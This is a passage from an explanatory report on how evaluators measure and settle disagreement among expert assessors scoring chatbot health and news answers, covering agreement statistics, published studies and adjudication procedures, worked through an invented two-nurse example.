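These predictions assume that the extra assessors are as good as the first ones and that their errors are unrelated, which is optimistic for nurses with the same training. A high ICC(2,k) also doesn't mean that individual assessors agree. Five nurses whose average has a reliability of 0.82 still disagree with one another as often as the original two. Reports should therefore state which ICC they use, since only the single-assessor figure describes agreement.

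### Missing scores

Assessors on a large panel rarely all score every item. Dropping every item that lacks a score can waste most of the data, but Krippendorff's alpha uses any item with at least two scores. Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, simulated panels of five and ten raters and deleted up to half of the scores at random. Alpha stayed within 1 percent of the true value. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for several raters that needs complete data, was more than 20 percent too low once half of the scores were missing.

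Items may also have different numbers of assessors. Borgohain and Mariathas handle this by counting the pairs of assessors who disagree about an item:

disagreement = 2 × passes × fails ÷ (n × (n − 1))

Here *n* is the number of assessors who scored the item. Disagreement is 1 when two physicians split, but 0.6 when five split three to two, because six of the ten possible pairs disagree.

Measured agreement can be misleadingly high if assessors skip the answers they find hard. If one nurse had left 20 of the 30 disputed answers blank, the two would have agreed on 170 of the remaining 180, or 94 percent. The evaluating body should ask for a score on every answer and let assessors flag doubts separately. It should also publish how many scores are missing and which criteria they affect.

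### How precise the figures are

A different set of 200 answers would have given a somewhat different kappa. *Bootstrapping* estimates how different by resampling the answers the nurses have already scored. The procedure is like drawing slips of paper, each showing both nurses' scores for one answer. The evaluator draws a slip, records the scores and puts it back, then calculates kappa after 200 draws. Some answers will appear several times and others not at all. After 1,000 rounds, the evaluator sorts the kappas and removes the lowest 25 and the highest 25. The range of the remaining values is a 95 percent confidence interval.

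For the two nurses, the interval for kappa runs from about 0.3 to a little over 0.6. The interval for percent agreement is narrower, at about 80 to 90 percent, because kappa depends heavily on the 50 answers that at least one nurse failed.

Evaluators have to keep both scores for an answer together when they resample. Krippendorff's proposed method for alpha, which some common software uses, doesn't do this. When Zapf and colleagues tested it on samples of 100 items, its 95 percent intervals typically contained the true value only about 60 percent of the time, compared with close to 95 percent for the standard bootstrap. They also found that the usual textbook formula for Fleiss' kappa gives intervals that miss the true value too often.

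Even a good confidence interval for kappa accounts only for the uncertainty from sampling the answers. Gwet (2008), in *Variance Estimation of Nominal-Scale Inter-Rater Reliability with Random Selection of Raters*, points out that the usual methods ignore the uncertainty from sampling the raters. Another pair of nurses rating the same answers could therefore produce a kappa well outside the interval.

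### Agreement on each criterion

A single agreement figure for the whole rubric can hide a criterion that assessors apply inconsistently. Suppose the nurses also checked whether the chatbot falsely claimed to be a doctor, and agreed on 198 of the 200 answers. Overall agreement would rise from 85 to 92 percent, even though the nurses agreed no more often on the urgent-care clause.

Combining criteria can mislead even more when evaluators use kappa. If two assessors score at random, each passing 90 percent of answers on one criterion and 10 percent on another, they agree 82 percent of the time on each. Chance predicts exactly that, so kappa is 0 for both criteria. If the evaluator pools the criteria, each assessor has passed half of the items overall, so chance agreement drops to 50 percent. Kappa then rises to 0.64, only because one criterion has a higher pass rate than the other.

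Agreement can differ considerably from one criterion to another. In Goel and colleagues' research plan study, the automated judges had an overall kappa of about 0.37 to 0.42, but kappa was roughly 0.6 on whether a plan satisfied everything a criterion asked for and below 0.35 on whether a plan justified its approach well. Someone revising the rubric would need these separate figures to know where to start.

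### Where the thresholds come from

*The measurement of observer agreement for categorical data* (1977), by the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch, provides the most popular scale for judging whether 0.48 is good. It labels ranges of kappa from "poor" to "almost perfect". The psychologist Domenic Cicchetti published different ranges in 1994 for tests used in psychology. Krippendorff advised relying on data only when alpha is at least 0.80, and drawing tentative conclusions when it is between 0.67 and 0.80. Those two thresholds began as a working policy in a 1960s study of television violence that Krippendorff co-wrote.

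| Guideline | Bands | Verdict on 0.48 |
|---|---|---|
| Landis and Koch | 0 to 0.20 slight, 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, above 0.80 almost perfect | Moderate |
| Cicchetti | Below 0.40 poor, 0.40 to 0.59 fair, 0.60 to 0.74 good, 0.75 and above excellent | Fair |
| Krippendorff | 0.80 and above reliable, 0.67 to 0.80 tentative | Too low even for tentative conclusions |

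A developer could call the nurses' agreement "moderate" and a critic could call it unusable, each citing a respected authority. None of the cut-offs was calculated from how much error a decision can tolerate. According to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, Landis and Koch acknowledged that their bands were arbitrary but still recommended them as a useful guide. Zapf and colleagues urge caution with fixed cut-offs because the coefficients depend so much on how common each category is. The nurses' agreement would have looked much better on any of these scales if their scores had been evenly split.

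Thresholds can still be useful as warnings. Jafari and colleagues compared their psychiatrists' ICCs of 0.087 to 0.295 with a customary minimum of 0.40, and results that far below the minimum would be worrying wherever it was set. Using the labels to defend a borderline result is harder to justify.

Applying the labels to AC1 is worse, because Landis and Koch wrote them for kappa. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, one pair of clinicians diagnosing a personality disorder had a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757, so the same diagnoses showed "moderate" agreement by kappa and "substantial" agreement by AC1. Vach and Gerke want researchers to stop using the labels this way. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, a review of methods for radiology, also describes the practice as inappropriate.

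The University of York teaching page *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* says that how much agreement is enough depends on what the scores are for. In the invented example, the nurses agreed on 150 passes and the chatbot needs 10 more from the 30 disputed answers, so the disagreements could easily change the result. If the nurses had agreed on 175 passes, the verdict would not have been in doubt even with a kappa of 0.2, provided the agreed passes were right.

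### Agreement is not correctness

No agreement measure can show whether the agreed passes are right. If each answer deserves either a pass or a fail, one of the nurses must be wrong about each disputed answer. That makes at least 30 errors among the 400 scores, so the nurses' average accuracy can't be higher than 92.5 percent. If both nurses were also wrong about all 170 answers they agreed on, their average accuracy would be only 7.5 percent, and kappa would still be 0.48.

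Assessors often agree on a wrong answer when a task is hard. In the bar experiment by Zhao and colleagues, pairs of people agreed 52 percent of the time on the hardest comparisons, where the bars differed by one pixel. Based on the researchers' estimate of guessing, about 19 percent of all pairs agreed on the wrong bar, more than a third of the agreements.

Assessors can also agree because they share a standard that others would reject. In Goel and colleagues' study, the three automated judges agreed with one another moderately well about whether plans met the rubric. Each judge's kappa with the majority of human experts was lower, between about 0.10 and 0.25. The judges were much stricter than the experts, and when most experts thought a plan had met a criterion, the judges agreed less than half the time. The judges weren't necessarily wrong, because the experts had been lenient about partial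 fulfilment, but the judges' agreement with one another doesn't show that they were right.

Low agreement is more informative than high agreement. Krippendorff warns in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti* that unreliable data reduce the chance of reaching valid conclusions. A low kappa shows that something is wrong with the rubric, the assessors or the question itself. If kappa is high, the evaluating body still has to check some of the agreed answers against an independent source, such as clinical guidelines or a specialist who hasn't seen the scores.

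### What to report

The table of counts for each criterion is the most useful thing to publish, because readers can calculate any of the coefficients from it. The evaluating body should also give percent agreement, kappa or alpha with a bootstrap interval, and AC1 next to the table. It should also state how many of the answers failed by at least one nurse were failed by both (here 20 out of 50), because readers can understand that figure without statistical training.

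Reporting several measures takes little extra work, because the free software package irrCAC calculates percent agreement, kappa, alpha and AC1 from a single table. *Accuracy of owner-reported diagnoses for dogs enrolled in the Dog Aging Project*, which compares owners' reports of their dogs' illnesses with veterinary records, gives the counts, percent agreement, kappa and AC1 together. It explains that kappa tends to be very low for rare conditions. It also treats any coefficient above 0.60, including AC1, as substantial, the practice that Vach and Gerke criticise.

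The evaluating body should name its main coefficient when it sets the pass mark, so that it can't choose the one that gives 0.79 over the one that gives 0.48 after seeing the results. All the figures should come from the first round of scoring, before anyone re-examines the 30 disputed answers.

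## How far qualified assessors agree, and why they differ

The two nurses disagreed on 30 of the 200 answers, or 15 percent. Qualified people often disagree more than that, though the amount varied widely across three studies from 2026. Psychiatrists who scored chatbot answers on mental health hardly agreed at all, two experts who labelled answers about the news agreed fairly well, and physicians who judged medical answers disagreed on more than a fifth of them. The researchers used different scales and different measures of agreement, so it makes little sense to rank the results, but they can help explain why assessors disagree.

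### Three psychiatrists

Jafari and colleagues wrote messages from imaginary users with problems such as depression, psychosis, eating disorders and ADHD. They varied how severe each problem was and how openly the user described it. Four chatbots wrote 90 answers each. After their calibration session, the three psychiatrists scored all 360 answers on eight factors, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), without knowing which chatbot had written each one.

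| Factor | ICC(2,1) | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and ethical disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | −0.024 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.131 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 |

Even the average of the three psychiatrists' scores had a reliability of only 0.56 for active listening and 0.22 for boundaries.

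The psychiatrists disagreed a good deal about every topic, but most about answers to users who were hallucinating, suicidal or harming themselves. The three scores for an answer typically lay 0.60 points from their average for hallucinations and for suicidal thoughts, 0.57 for self-harm, and 0.46 for ADHD, where the psychiatrists agreed most. This is worrying because a bad answer to a suicidal user can do the most damage. But the gap between suicidal thoughts and ADHD was only about 0.14 points (95 percent confidence interval 0.02 to 0.26), with 36 answers in each category.

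Agreement was lowest on "boundaries", which covers how clearly an answer explains the chatbot's role and limits and advises professional help when the user needs it. One psychiatrist, rater C, gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2. Rater A gave 170 answers a 4, and C gave 163 of those a 2.

In an interview afterwards, rater C said they gave high scores only to answers that explicitly "reminded the user that they were AI" and not a professional. C reasoned that a chatbot can't know how isolated users are or whom else they might consult. Rater A was satisfied if an answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Both positions are reasonable, but very few answers met C's standard.

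The negative alpha means the assessors agreed less than chance would predict. A large, consistent difference in how strictly assessors score can cause this, even when nobody ranks the answers in opposite orders. Suppose one assessor gives every answer a 4 and another gives every answer a 2. They disagree every time, but two scores drawn at random from the combined pool would differ only about half the time, so alpha is about 1 − 1 ÷ 0.5 = −1.

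### When the answers are too similar

A low ICC can also mean that the answers hardly differ in quality. Suppose differences in the assessors' leniency and chance variation together add a variance of 0.4. If the quality of the answers has a variance of 0.1, the ICC is 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2. If the same assessors score a more mixed set of answers with a quality variance of 0.6, the ICC is 0.6 ÷ 1.0 = 0.6, although they are no better at scoring.

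This probably affected the two harm factors. Each psychiatrist's average score for them was between 3.9 and 4.8 out of 5, so most of the answers must have seemed fairly safe. A comparison with empathy also suggests this. Across the four chatbots, the psychiatrists' three scores lay about 0.48 points from their average for severity of harm and 0.60 for empathy, yet the ICC for severity of harm was slightly lower.

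The set seems to have contained few dangerous answers, so the low figures for harm don't show that psychiatrists can't recognise them. The low figures do mean that these scores are a poor basis for comparing the safety of the 360 answers. To find out whether assessors can spot dangerous answers, an evaluating body would have to include enough of them and report that it had done so.

Similar answers can't explain the result for boundaries, because the three scores there lay about 0.77 points from their average, much further apart than on harm.

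Jafari and colleagues argue that the psychiatrists held coherent but incompatible clinical views. They say A cared most about avoiding harm, B about whether an answer would lead someone to seek help, and C about cultural context. As evidence, they describe C as consistently strict, finding the answers both less adequate and more harmful than the others did. But a 5 on their rubric's harm factors means no foreseeable harm or no harmful content, and C gave the highest harm scores of the three, averaging 4.73 and 4.78. Unless C read the scale backwards, C considered the answers safer than the others did. The interviews are still good evidence of a real difference over boundaries, but the scores don't show that C was consistently strict.

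### Would a stricter rubric have prevented the split?

The rubric for boundaries had no score for an answer that lacked a disclaimer but didn't overstep. A 2 was for an answer that had no disclaimer and overstepped into diagnosis or treatment plans, a 3 was for a partial disclaimer with slightly bossy advice, and a 4 required a clear statement of the chatbot's role, plus a referral when warranted. A psychiatrist who cared most about the missing disclaimer would choose a 2, as C seems to have done, while one who cared most about whether the chatbot kept to its role would go higher, as A seems to have done.

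A stricter rubric could have asked separately whether the answer contains a statement that it comes from an AI, avoids diagnosing the user, and recommends professional help when needed. The psychiatrists would probably have agreed almost perfectly on the first question, because anyone can see whether the statement is there.

Jafari and colleagues doubt that more calibration would have helped, because they attribute the split to clinical philosophy rather than misunderstanding. They also warn that long discussion can produce conformity instead of independent judgment. Both points are fair, but they concern training the psychiatrists and don't address fixing the rubric. The psychiatrists were also interviewed after scoring, so they may partly have been justifying the scores they had given.

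A stricter rubric would probably have removed most of the split from the scores, but A and C would still have disagreed about whether a chatbot must say that it is an AI. The person writing the rubric would have had to decide that question for them.

The *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) describes an early round of VERA-MH, an evaluation of how chatbots respond to people at risk of suicide. In that round, 15 licensed clinicians agreed with one another between 36 and 48 percent of the time, depending on the question. The team attributed the disagreement partly to limited training in using the rubric.

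For a later version, reported in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) gave clinicians more training and a form with 30 specific items. The rubric also specified how to rate the behavior that had divided the psychiatrists. A chatbot that fails to disclose or remind users that it is an AI gets the middle rating, "suboptimal but low potential for harm". Three of the six licensed clinicians rated each of 90 simulated conversations on five dimensions of safety. Alpha was 0.77, with an interval of 0.71 to 0.82.

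That agreement is far higher than the psychiatrists', but the rubric may not explain all of the difference. The conversations, clinicians and training all changed between the two rounds, and a match rate and alpha measure agreement differently. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the evaluation, so they may share standards that outsiders don't. The 0.77 also pools five dimensions, which can make agreement look higher than it is on each one.

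A detailed rubric can make disagreements rarer but larger. The three clinicians were unanimous on 336 of the 450 ratings and split two to one on 113. When two clinicians differed, they most often chose "best practice" and "high potential for harm", the opposite ends of the scale. One reason may be the rule that the worst feature of a conversation decides its rating. If only one clinician notices that the chatbot left out a crisis line, that clinician's rating can drop from the top of the scale to the bottom.

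### Two experts on the news

For Forum AI's news evaluation, Goldfarb and colleagues had two experts independently apply editorial standards that neither had helped to write. The experts assigned each cited source to one of six types, such as scholarly, journalistic or commercial, and flagged outlets under state control. They also judged whether each answer was neutral and, if not, whether it leaned left, right or neither. The company wanted the experts' agreement to reach an alpha of at least 0.67.

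| What the experts labelled | Test items (approx.) | Alpha on test set | 95 percent interval | Lower bound at least 0.67? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source type | 150 | 0.83 | 0.76 to 0.89 | Yes |
| State control | 150 | 0.69 | 0.52 to 0.83 | No |
| Neutrality | 160 | 0.72 | 0.60 to 0.83 | No |
| Political lean | 100 | 0.65 | 0.51 to 0.78 | No |

Three of the four estimates reach 0.67, but only the one for source type does so with any certainty. For state control and neutrality, the true figure could easily be below 0.67. The intervals also don't account for the possibility that another pair of experts might agree more or less than these two did.

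Alpha for state control fell from 0.93 on the company's earlier calibration set to 0.69 on the test set. Goldfarb and colleagues point out that state-controlled outlets were rare in the test set, which plausibly explains the drop, since alpha tends to fall when one category is rare. Their explanation for the weaker result on political lean, that agreement is harder to reach with three categories, is less convincing because source type had six and the best agreement. A more likely reason is that recognising a newspaper takes less interpretation than deciding whether an answer leans left.

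These experts agreed much more than the psychiatrists did, although neutrality is as contested as a chatbot's proper boundaries. One reason is that the company had already made many of the difficult choices. For example, if a user asks for an argument in favour of one side, an answer that supplies it counts as neutral and a refusal does not. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable people could draw the lines elsewhere. The 0.72 shows how well two experts could apply Forum AI's definition, but not how many experts would endorse it.

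### Physicians and HealthBench

Borgohain and Mariathas analysed a far larger set of 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians, each a yes or no on whether a chatbot's answer met one of HealthBench's consensus criteria. The judgments covered 29,511 cases, each pairing one answer with one criterion. Most cases (94 percent) were judged by two physicians, and the rest by up to five. The physicians disagreed on 22.5 percent of all cases, and on 25.8 percent of those about emergency referrals, the subject closest to the nurses' task.

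The researchers then attributed 2.4 percent of the variation in the judgments to differences in how lenient the physicians were, and 15.8 percent to differences in how easy the criteria were to meet. The remaining 81.8 percent was unexplained, and they treated it as a combination of disagreement that depends on the particular case and chance variation in each physician's judgment.

The residual overstates the disagreement between physicians, because the model has no term for the individual case. If both physicians agree that one answer meets a criterion and another fails it, their judgments still vary between the two answers, and the model includes that variation in the residual along with any disagreement.

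The published figures allow a rough correction. When two physicians agree on a case, their scores have no variance. When they split, the variance is 0.5. Two physicians differ about 22 percent of the time, so the average variance within a case is

0.22 × 0.5 = 0.11

The total variance of the judgments is 0.181, which makes the share due to disagreement

0.11 ÷ 0.181 ≈ 61 percent

This includes the 2.4 percent for leniency, which leaves about 58 percentage points of disagreement in the residual. The other 23 or so points of the residual are real differences between answers that the physicians recognised. Disagreement over particular cases is still the largest component, but it is well below 81.8 percent.

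The physicians said yes in 77 percent of these judgments, so two chosen at random would differ about 35 percent of the time. This gives a rough alpha of 1 − 0.22 ÷ 0.354 = 0.38. The nurses' alpha of 0.48 is somewhat better, though they had only one criterion to apply.

Differences in leniency accounted for a much smaller share of the disagreement among HealthBench's physicians than among the psychiatrists. The yes/no format may be part of the reason. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points, so replacing a few harsh or lenient physicians would have barely reduced disagreement.

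### Missing context and medical ambiguity

Physicians had separately labelled some HealthBench conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained, and Borgohain and Mariathas used these labels to compare 8,526 cases. Physicians split on 13.2 percent of cases where the conversation contained no uncertainty, and on 28.0 percent where it lacked information or was ambiguously worded. The odds of a split (the ratio of split cases to unanimous ones) were 2.55 times as high in the second group (95 percent confidence interval 2.13 to 3.06).

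Uncertainty in the medicine itself had no detectable effect on how often physicians disagreed. When it was the only uncertainty, they split on 13.4 percent of cases, almost the same as when there was none. The interval for the odds of disagreement runs from 18 percent lower to 25 percent higher, so a modest effect is possible. One possible explanation is that two physicians who know the evidence on a treatment is mixed can agree that an answer should say so. If they don't know whether the patient is pregnant, however, each may assume something different and judge the answer accordingly.

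This is encouraging for evaluators, who can add missing facts to a test case but can't resolve open questions in medicine. But the labels explained only about 3 percent of the variation in disagreement, so most of the disagreement would remain even if evaluators filled every gap. The comparison also doesn't adjust for the criteria, which differed between conversations. Physicians split most often on criteria about seeking context, at a rate of 30.0 percent, so some of the difference between the groups of conversations may come from the criteria.

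Borgohain and Mariathas tested whether physicians agree more within their own specialty and found no effect, but the test was weak. They didn't have the physicians' specialties, so they inferred each one from the type of case the physician had judged most often. That type made up only 42 percent of a physician's cases on average, and a language model had assigned the types. Many of the guesses were probably wrong, which would hide a real effect, as the researchers acknowledge. The result is therefore not a good reason for an evaluating body to use assessors from outside the relevant specialty.

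### The "10-point" clinician tool

In *Clinicians Created a Tool to Grade Medical AI*, Yesil (October 2026) reported that a rubric called OMNI showed even expert clinicians struggle to agree on whether AI health advice is acceptable. The rubric, presented in *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* (Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues, 2026), has ten domains, such as accuracy, safety and empathy. Clinicians score each one on a four-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", or mark it as not applicable.

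Fifteen clinicians used a four-point agreement scale to rate 250 outputs, including answers to health questions from Reddit, medical images and videos, and letters between doctors. Depending on the task, two clinicians chose the same response between 30.8 and 53.4 percent of the time. These rates are low, but they count "agree" and "strongly agree" as different responses. When Cornelisse and colleagues merged the four points into two, agreement rose to between 59.3 and 79.6 percent. They conclude that much of the variation was in how strongly the clinicians felt, not in whether they approved of an output.

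This is partly right, and it makes the news report seem too bleak. But merging categories raises agreement, including agreement by chance. On the Reddit questions, more than 90 percent of one chatbot's ratings were favourable in nine of the ten domains. Two clinicians who each gave favourable ratings that often would match by chance on at least 82 percent of answers. A high match rate on these answers is therefore weak evidence that clinicians saw the same strengths and faults.

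The paper also gives chance-corrected agreement of 0.49 to 0.80, measured with AC2, a version of Gwet's AC1 for ordered scales. AC1 tends to stay high when most ratings are favourable, so these figures can't be compared with Forum AI's alphas.

OMNI requires clinicians to imagine an expert's answer before scoring, which may have added to the disagreement. Eight of the 15 said they were only "somewhat confident" in imagining such an answer. Two clinicians who imagine different ideal answers will score the same output differently, even if they read the rubric the same way. All 15 were also investigators on the study, so clinicians with no connection to the project might agree less.

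### Four causes of disagreement

Assessors' scores can differ because of slips, unclear wording, missing information or different values. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) credits Sandri and colleagues with a very similar list, from their 2023 research on offensive language. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) found the same four causes after reviewing 132 publications and interviewing ten people who had worked on data labelling. They added a fifth, the wrong kind of assessor, such as an AI where the task calls for human preferences. An evaluating body deals with this when it chooses its panel.

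The 30 answers on which the nurses disagreed could include all four causes.

| Cause | Example from the chatbot evaluation | Typical sign | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | The instruction to go to the emergency department is in the last line, and one nurse misses it | The nurse gives a different score on a second reading | Shorter sessions, feedback, retraining |
| Unclear wording | The answer says "get to a hospital", and the rubric doesn't say whether this counts without the word "now" | Several disputes involve the same phrase | A clearer rule with an example |
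| Missing information | The user writes "it's the same pain as last time", and the nurses can't see the earlier conversation | The nurses assume different facts | The full conversation, or removing the item |
| Different values | One nurse accepts gentle wording because a frightened user may stop reading, while the other wants a blunt order | The nurses agree on the facts and the wording but still differ | An open decision about which view the rubric should follow |

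The direction of the disputes is an easy first clue to their cause, because careless mistakes should go both ways, while a difference in standards usually makes one assessor consistently stricter. The first nurse alone passed 18 of the disputed answers, and the second nurse alone passed 12. If each dispute were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would happen about 36 percent of the time, so it is not good evidence that one nurse is more lenient. The psychiatrists' disagreements were more one-sided. Rater A scored higher than Rater C in 52 percent of comparisons and lower in 15 percent.

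An even split doesn't prove that the disputes were slips, because the nurses could hold different views on two separate questions whose effects happen to cancel out. A better test is to compare each nurse's scores on repeated items. A nurse who changes a score may have slipped the first time, or the answer may be borderline. If both nurses repeat their original scores, carelessness probably doesn't explain the dispute, and the body should look at the rubric, the item or the nurses' views.

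Few researchers check whether assessors agree with themselves. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which only 56 of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers reported this. One of their interviewees didn't know that anyone checked. The psychiatrists scored each answer once, and no HealthBench physician judged the same case twice, so neither study can show how much of the disagreement came from slips. Slips could account for a lot of it. Borgohain and Mariathas cite research on breast biopsies in which pathologists who had diagnosed atypia, a borderline finding, repeated their own diagnosis only 53 percent of the time.

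Misjudging why assessors disagree can be expensive and unfair. Harvey and colleagues describe research on managers who treated widespread disagreement as carelessness, rejected many people's work and refused to pay them. When many assessors disagree about the same items, the instructions or the items are more likely to be at fault than the assessors. Firing one of the nurses over "get to a hospital" would leave the next nurse with the same ambiguous rule.

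A single dispute can also have several causes. The psychiatrists' split over boundaries came partly from a case missing from the rubric and partly from different views of what a chatbot owes its users. For both unclear wording and differing values, Harvey and colleagues suggest better instructions and a better set of labels. Both remedies should make the scores more alike. If the wording was unclear, better instructions explain what the rubric was meant to say. But if values differ, writing new instructions means choosing one assessor's view over another's, and the evaluating body should say so in the rubric.

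## Settling disagreements instead of averaging them

The quickest way to score the nurses' 30 disputed answers is to count each as half a pass. Adding these to the 150 answers that both nurses passed gives 165, or 82.5 percent, so the chatbot clears its 80 percent mark. Other simple rules give different results from the same scores.

| Rule for the 30 disputed answers | Passes | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
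| Each counts as half a pass | 165 | 82.5 percent |
| An answer passes if either nurse passed it | 180 | 90 percent |
| An answer fails if either nurse failed it | 150 | 75 percent |

None of these rules requires anyone to read the answers. Adjudication takes more work, but in the example it settles 26 of the 30 answers and puts the pass rate between 79 and 81 percent. The verdict therefore depends on the four unsettled answers, and nobody could tell that from the average of 82.5 percent.

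### What averaging can fix

Averaging reduces random error, and it does so cheaply. Suppose a nurse's scores for clarity typically stray by 0.6 points because of tiredness or mood. If nine nurses score the same answer and their errors are unrelated, their average typically strays by only

0.6 ÷ √9 = 0.2 points

For a quality such as clarity, where no rule separates a 3 from a 4, the average of several scores is usually better than any single score. Meeting to discuss each small difference would waste the nurses' time.

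Averaging doesn't help when assessors apply different standards. Suppose a single psychiatrist's scores have a reliability of 0.269, near the top of the range that Jafari and colleagues found. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of nine such psychiatrists would have a reliability of

9 × 0.269 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.269) = 0.77

That reliability is above 0.75, the threshold for "excellent" on Cicchetti's scale, but the nine psychiatrists could still disagree about whether a chatbot must say that it is an AI. Suppose five of them give an answer without that statement a 4, and the other four give it a 2. The average is 3.1, although none of the nine thought the answer fit the rubric's description of a 3. With one more strict psychiatrist and one fewer lenient one, the average would have been 2.9. The high reliability means that another nine psychiatrists from the same pool would probably produce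 a similar average, but it is not evidence of which standard is right.

### From a second look to a vote

A full procedure for settling disputes has six steps, each requiring more resources than the one before. An item leaves the procedure as soon as a step settles the dispute over it.

1. Each assessor scores the item again without seeing the other's score. The evaluating body mixes disputed items with agreed ones, because an assessor who knows that a colleague disagreed may change a sound score to keep the peace.
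2. Assessors who still differ write down their reasons, citing the rubric and the words in the answer. They read each other's reasons, and either may change their score.
3. A third assessor scores the item from scratch.
4. A senior adjudicator examines the item, the rubric and the reasons, and writes a decision.
5. A larger panel discusses any item that the adjudicator can't decide from the rubric.
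6. The panel votes if discussion fails.

Few evaluations need all six. Forum AI relies mainly on the last three. Goldfarb and colleagues reserve the larger group for "reasonable pluralism", their term for deep disagreement between sensible experts. The larger group follows the same guidelines as the original experts.

This rule keeps most disputes from reaching the most expensive step, and it requires someone to check whether a dispute is about wording before anyone counts votes. Its weakness is that the larger group gets no new guidance. If the guidelines could settle the question, the senior expert would probably have settled it already. The group mainly adds opinions, so the choice of members can decide the outcome.

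Written reasons are useful even when they don't end a dispute. In *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication* (Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues, 2019), 36 sleep technologists in panels of three separately sorted 30-second stretches of overnight recordings into sleep stages. Members of the same panel disagreed on 4,543 of 10,349 stretches. They then took turns reviewing these disputes online. For each decision, they had to cite at least one of 36 guideline rules and mark how far the recording met its conditions. After all three had taken a turn, 1,667 disputes (37 percent) remained.

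The rules that technologists cited helped explain which disputes remained unresolved. Panels were least likely to resolve a dispute when members differed over whether a particular feature, such as slow brain waves, was in the recording. This kind of disagreement predicted the outcome better than differences in the technologists' experience or location. An evaluating body could learn from its assessors' reasons in the same way. For example, if the nurses cite the line about conditional advice in ten disputes, that line needs rewriting. More turns might have settled more of the sleep disputes, because the first technologist to review a case had no chance to answer the third.

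Across the 12 patients, the reviews shifted a technologist's figure for the share of sleep that was rapid-eye-movement sleep by between −7.5 and +1.4 percent. Doctors use this share when they assess sleep apnoea and some brain diseases.

Panels can settle disagreements online. *Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy* (Ali, Basham and colleagues, 2019) compared five panels of three eye specialists who graded the same 499 photographs for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. One panel settled its disagreements face to face, while the specialists on the other four took turns online. The online panels' final grades agreed closely with the face-to-face panel's, with weighted kappas from 0.921 to 0.963. The two online panels that graded specific features of each image as well as overall severity reached consensus in fewer rounds.

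Quadratic weights barely penalise differences of a single grade, but the comparison is still good evidence that an evaluating body does not need to get busy specialists into one room.

### What the adjudicator sees, and when

Online review also makes it easier to hide who said what. Before building their online system, Schaekermann and colleagues had three technologists discuss disputes in person. The discussion sometimes favoured the most dominant members or those who seemed most expert. Perceived experience and skill at arguing still mattered when the same three met by video. The researchers therefore switched to written comments and hid the technologists' names and backgrounds. Two sessions with three people are weak evidence, but perceived expertise could easily have the same effect when a senior emergency nurse disagrees with a recent graduate.

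Other people's opinions can sway an adjudicator even without names attached. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) asked general practitioners to look for factual errors in chatbot answers about cystic fibrosis and children's infections, and recorded their judgments before and after they read comments from earlier reviewers. At first, the doctors saw an error 65 percent of the time, saw none 22 percent of the time, and said they needed to do more research 12 percent of the time. After reading the comments, they changed almost all of the "more research" judgments and about a third of the "no error" judgments to "error."

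Some of those comments must have pointed out real mistakes that the doctors had overlooked, but Cecil and Freedman acknowledge that a convincing comment can also be wrong. They counted a section as containing an error if the doctor saw one at either stage, so comments could add error labels but never remove them.

An adjudicator should see the assessors' reasons after forming a first opinion, because they may point out something the adjudicator missed. *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* (Duggan, Reicher and colleagues, 2021) describes a chest X-ray on which individual radiologists missed a broken rib but quickly accepted it once a colleague pointed it out.

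In the invented example, the adjudicator first gets the user's messages, the chatbot's answer, the policy clause and the rubric, and records a provisional decision. The evaluating body then shows the adjudicator both nurses' reasons in random order, without their names or years of experience. The adjudicator writes a final decision and explains any change. Recording both decisions lets the body check how often the reasons changed the adjudicator's mind, and in which direction.

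The adjudicator shouldn't know the pass mark or the running total, because anyone who knew both could tell which decision would change the result. The body also mixes in some answers that both nurses passed or both failed, to keep the adjudicator from assuming that every answer is borderline and to provide a small check on the nurses' agreed scores.

### How the 30 answers come out

The 30 disputes divide among the four causes of disagreement as follows.

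| Cause | Disputed answers | Remedy | Pass | Fail | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | 8 | Second reading | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Unclear wording | 13 | Adjudicator's ruling on the rubric | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| Missing information | 5 | Full conversation | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Different values | 4 | None within the rubric | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 30 | | 8 | 18 | 4 |

The nurses resolve the eight slips by rereading the answers. In three, one nurse had missed an instruction at the end of a long answer. In the other five, one nurse had passed an answer without noticing that a later sentence suggested waiting until morning.

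The 13 wording disputes involve phrases such as "get to a hospital". The adjudicator rules that such a phrase passes only if the rest of the answer makes clear that the user should go now. Four of the 13 answers meet this condition. The ruling goes into a new version of the rubric, and the evaluating body searches the other 170 answers for similar phrases. Without this search, it might fail a disputed answer for wording that both nurses had accepted in another answer. The search changes no scores in this example, but it could easily do so in a real evaluation.

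The evaluating body can resolve the five disputes over missing information without a ruling. It collected the answers through its own accounts, so it can retrieve the earlier messages that the nurses didn't see. After the adjudicator reads those messages, one answer passes and four fail.

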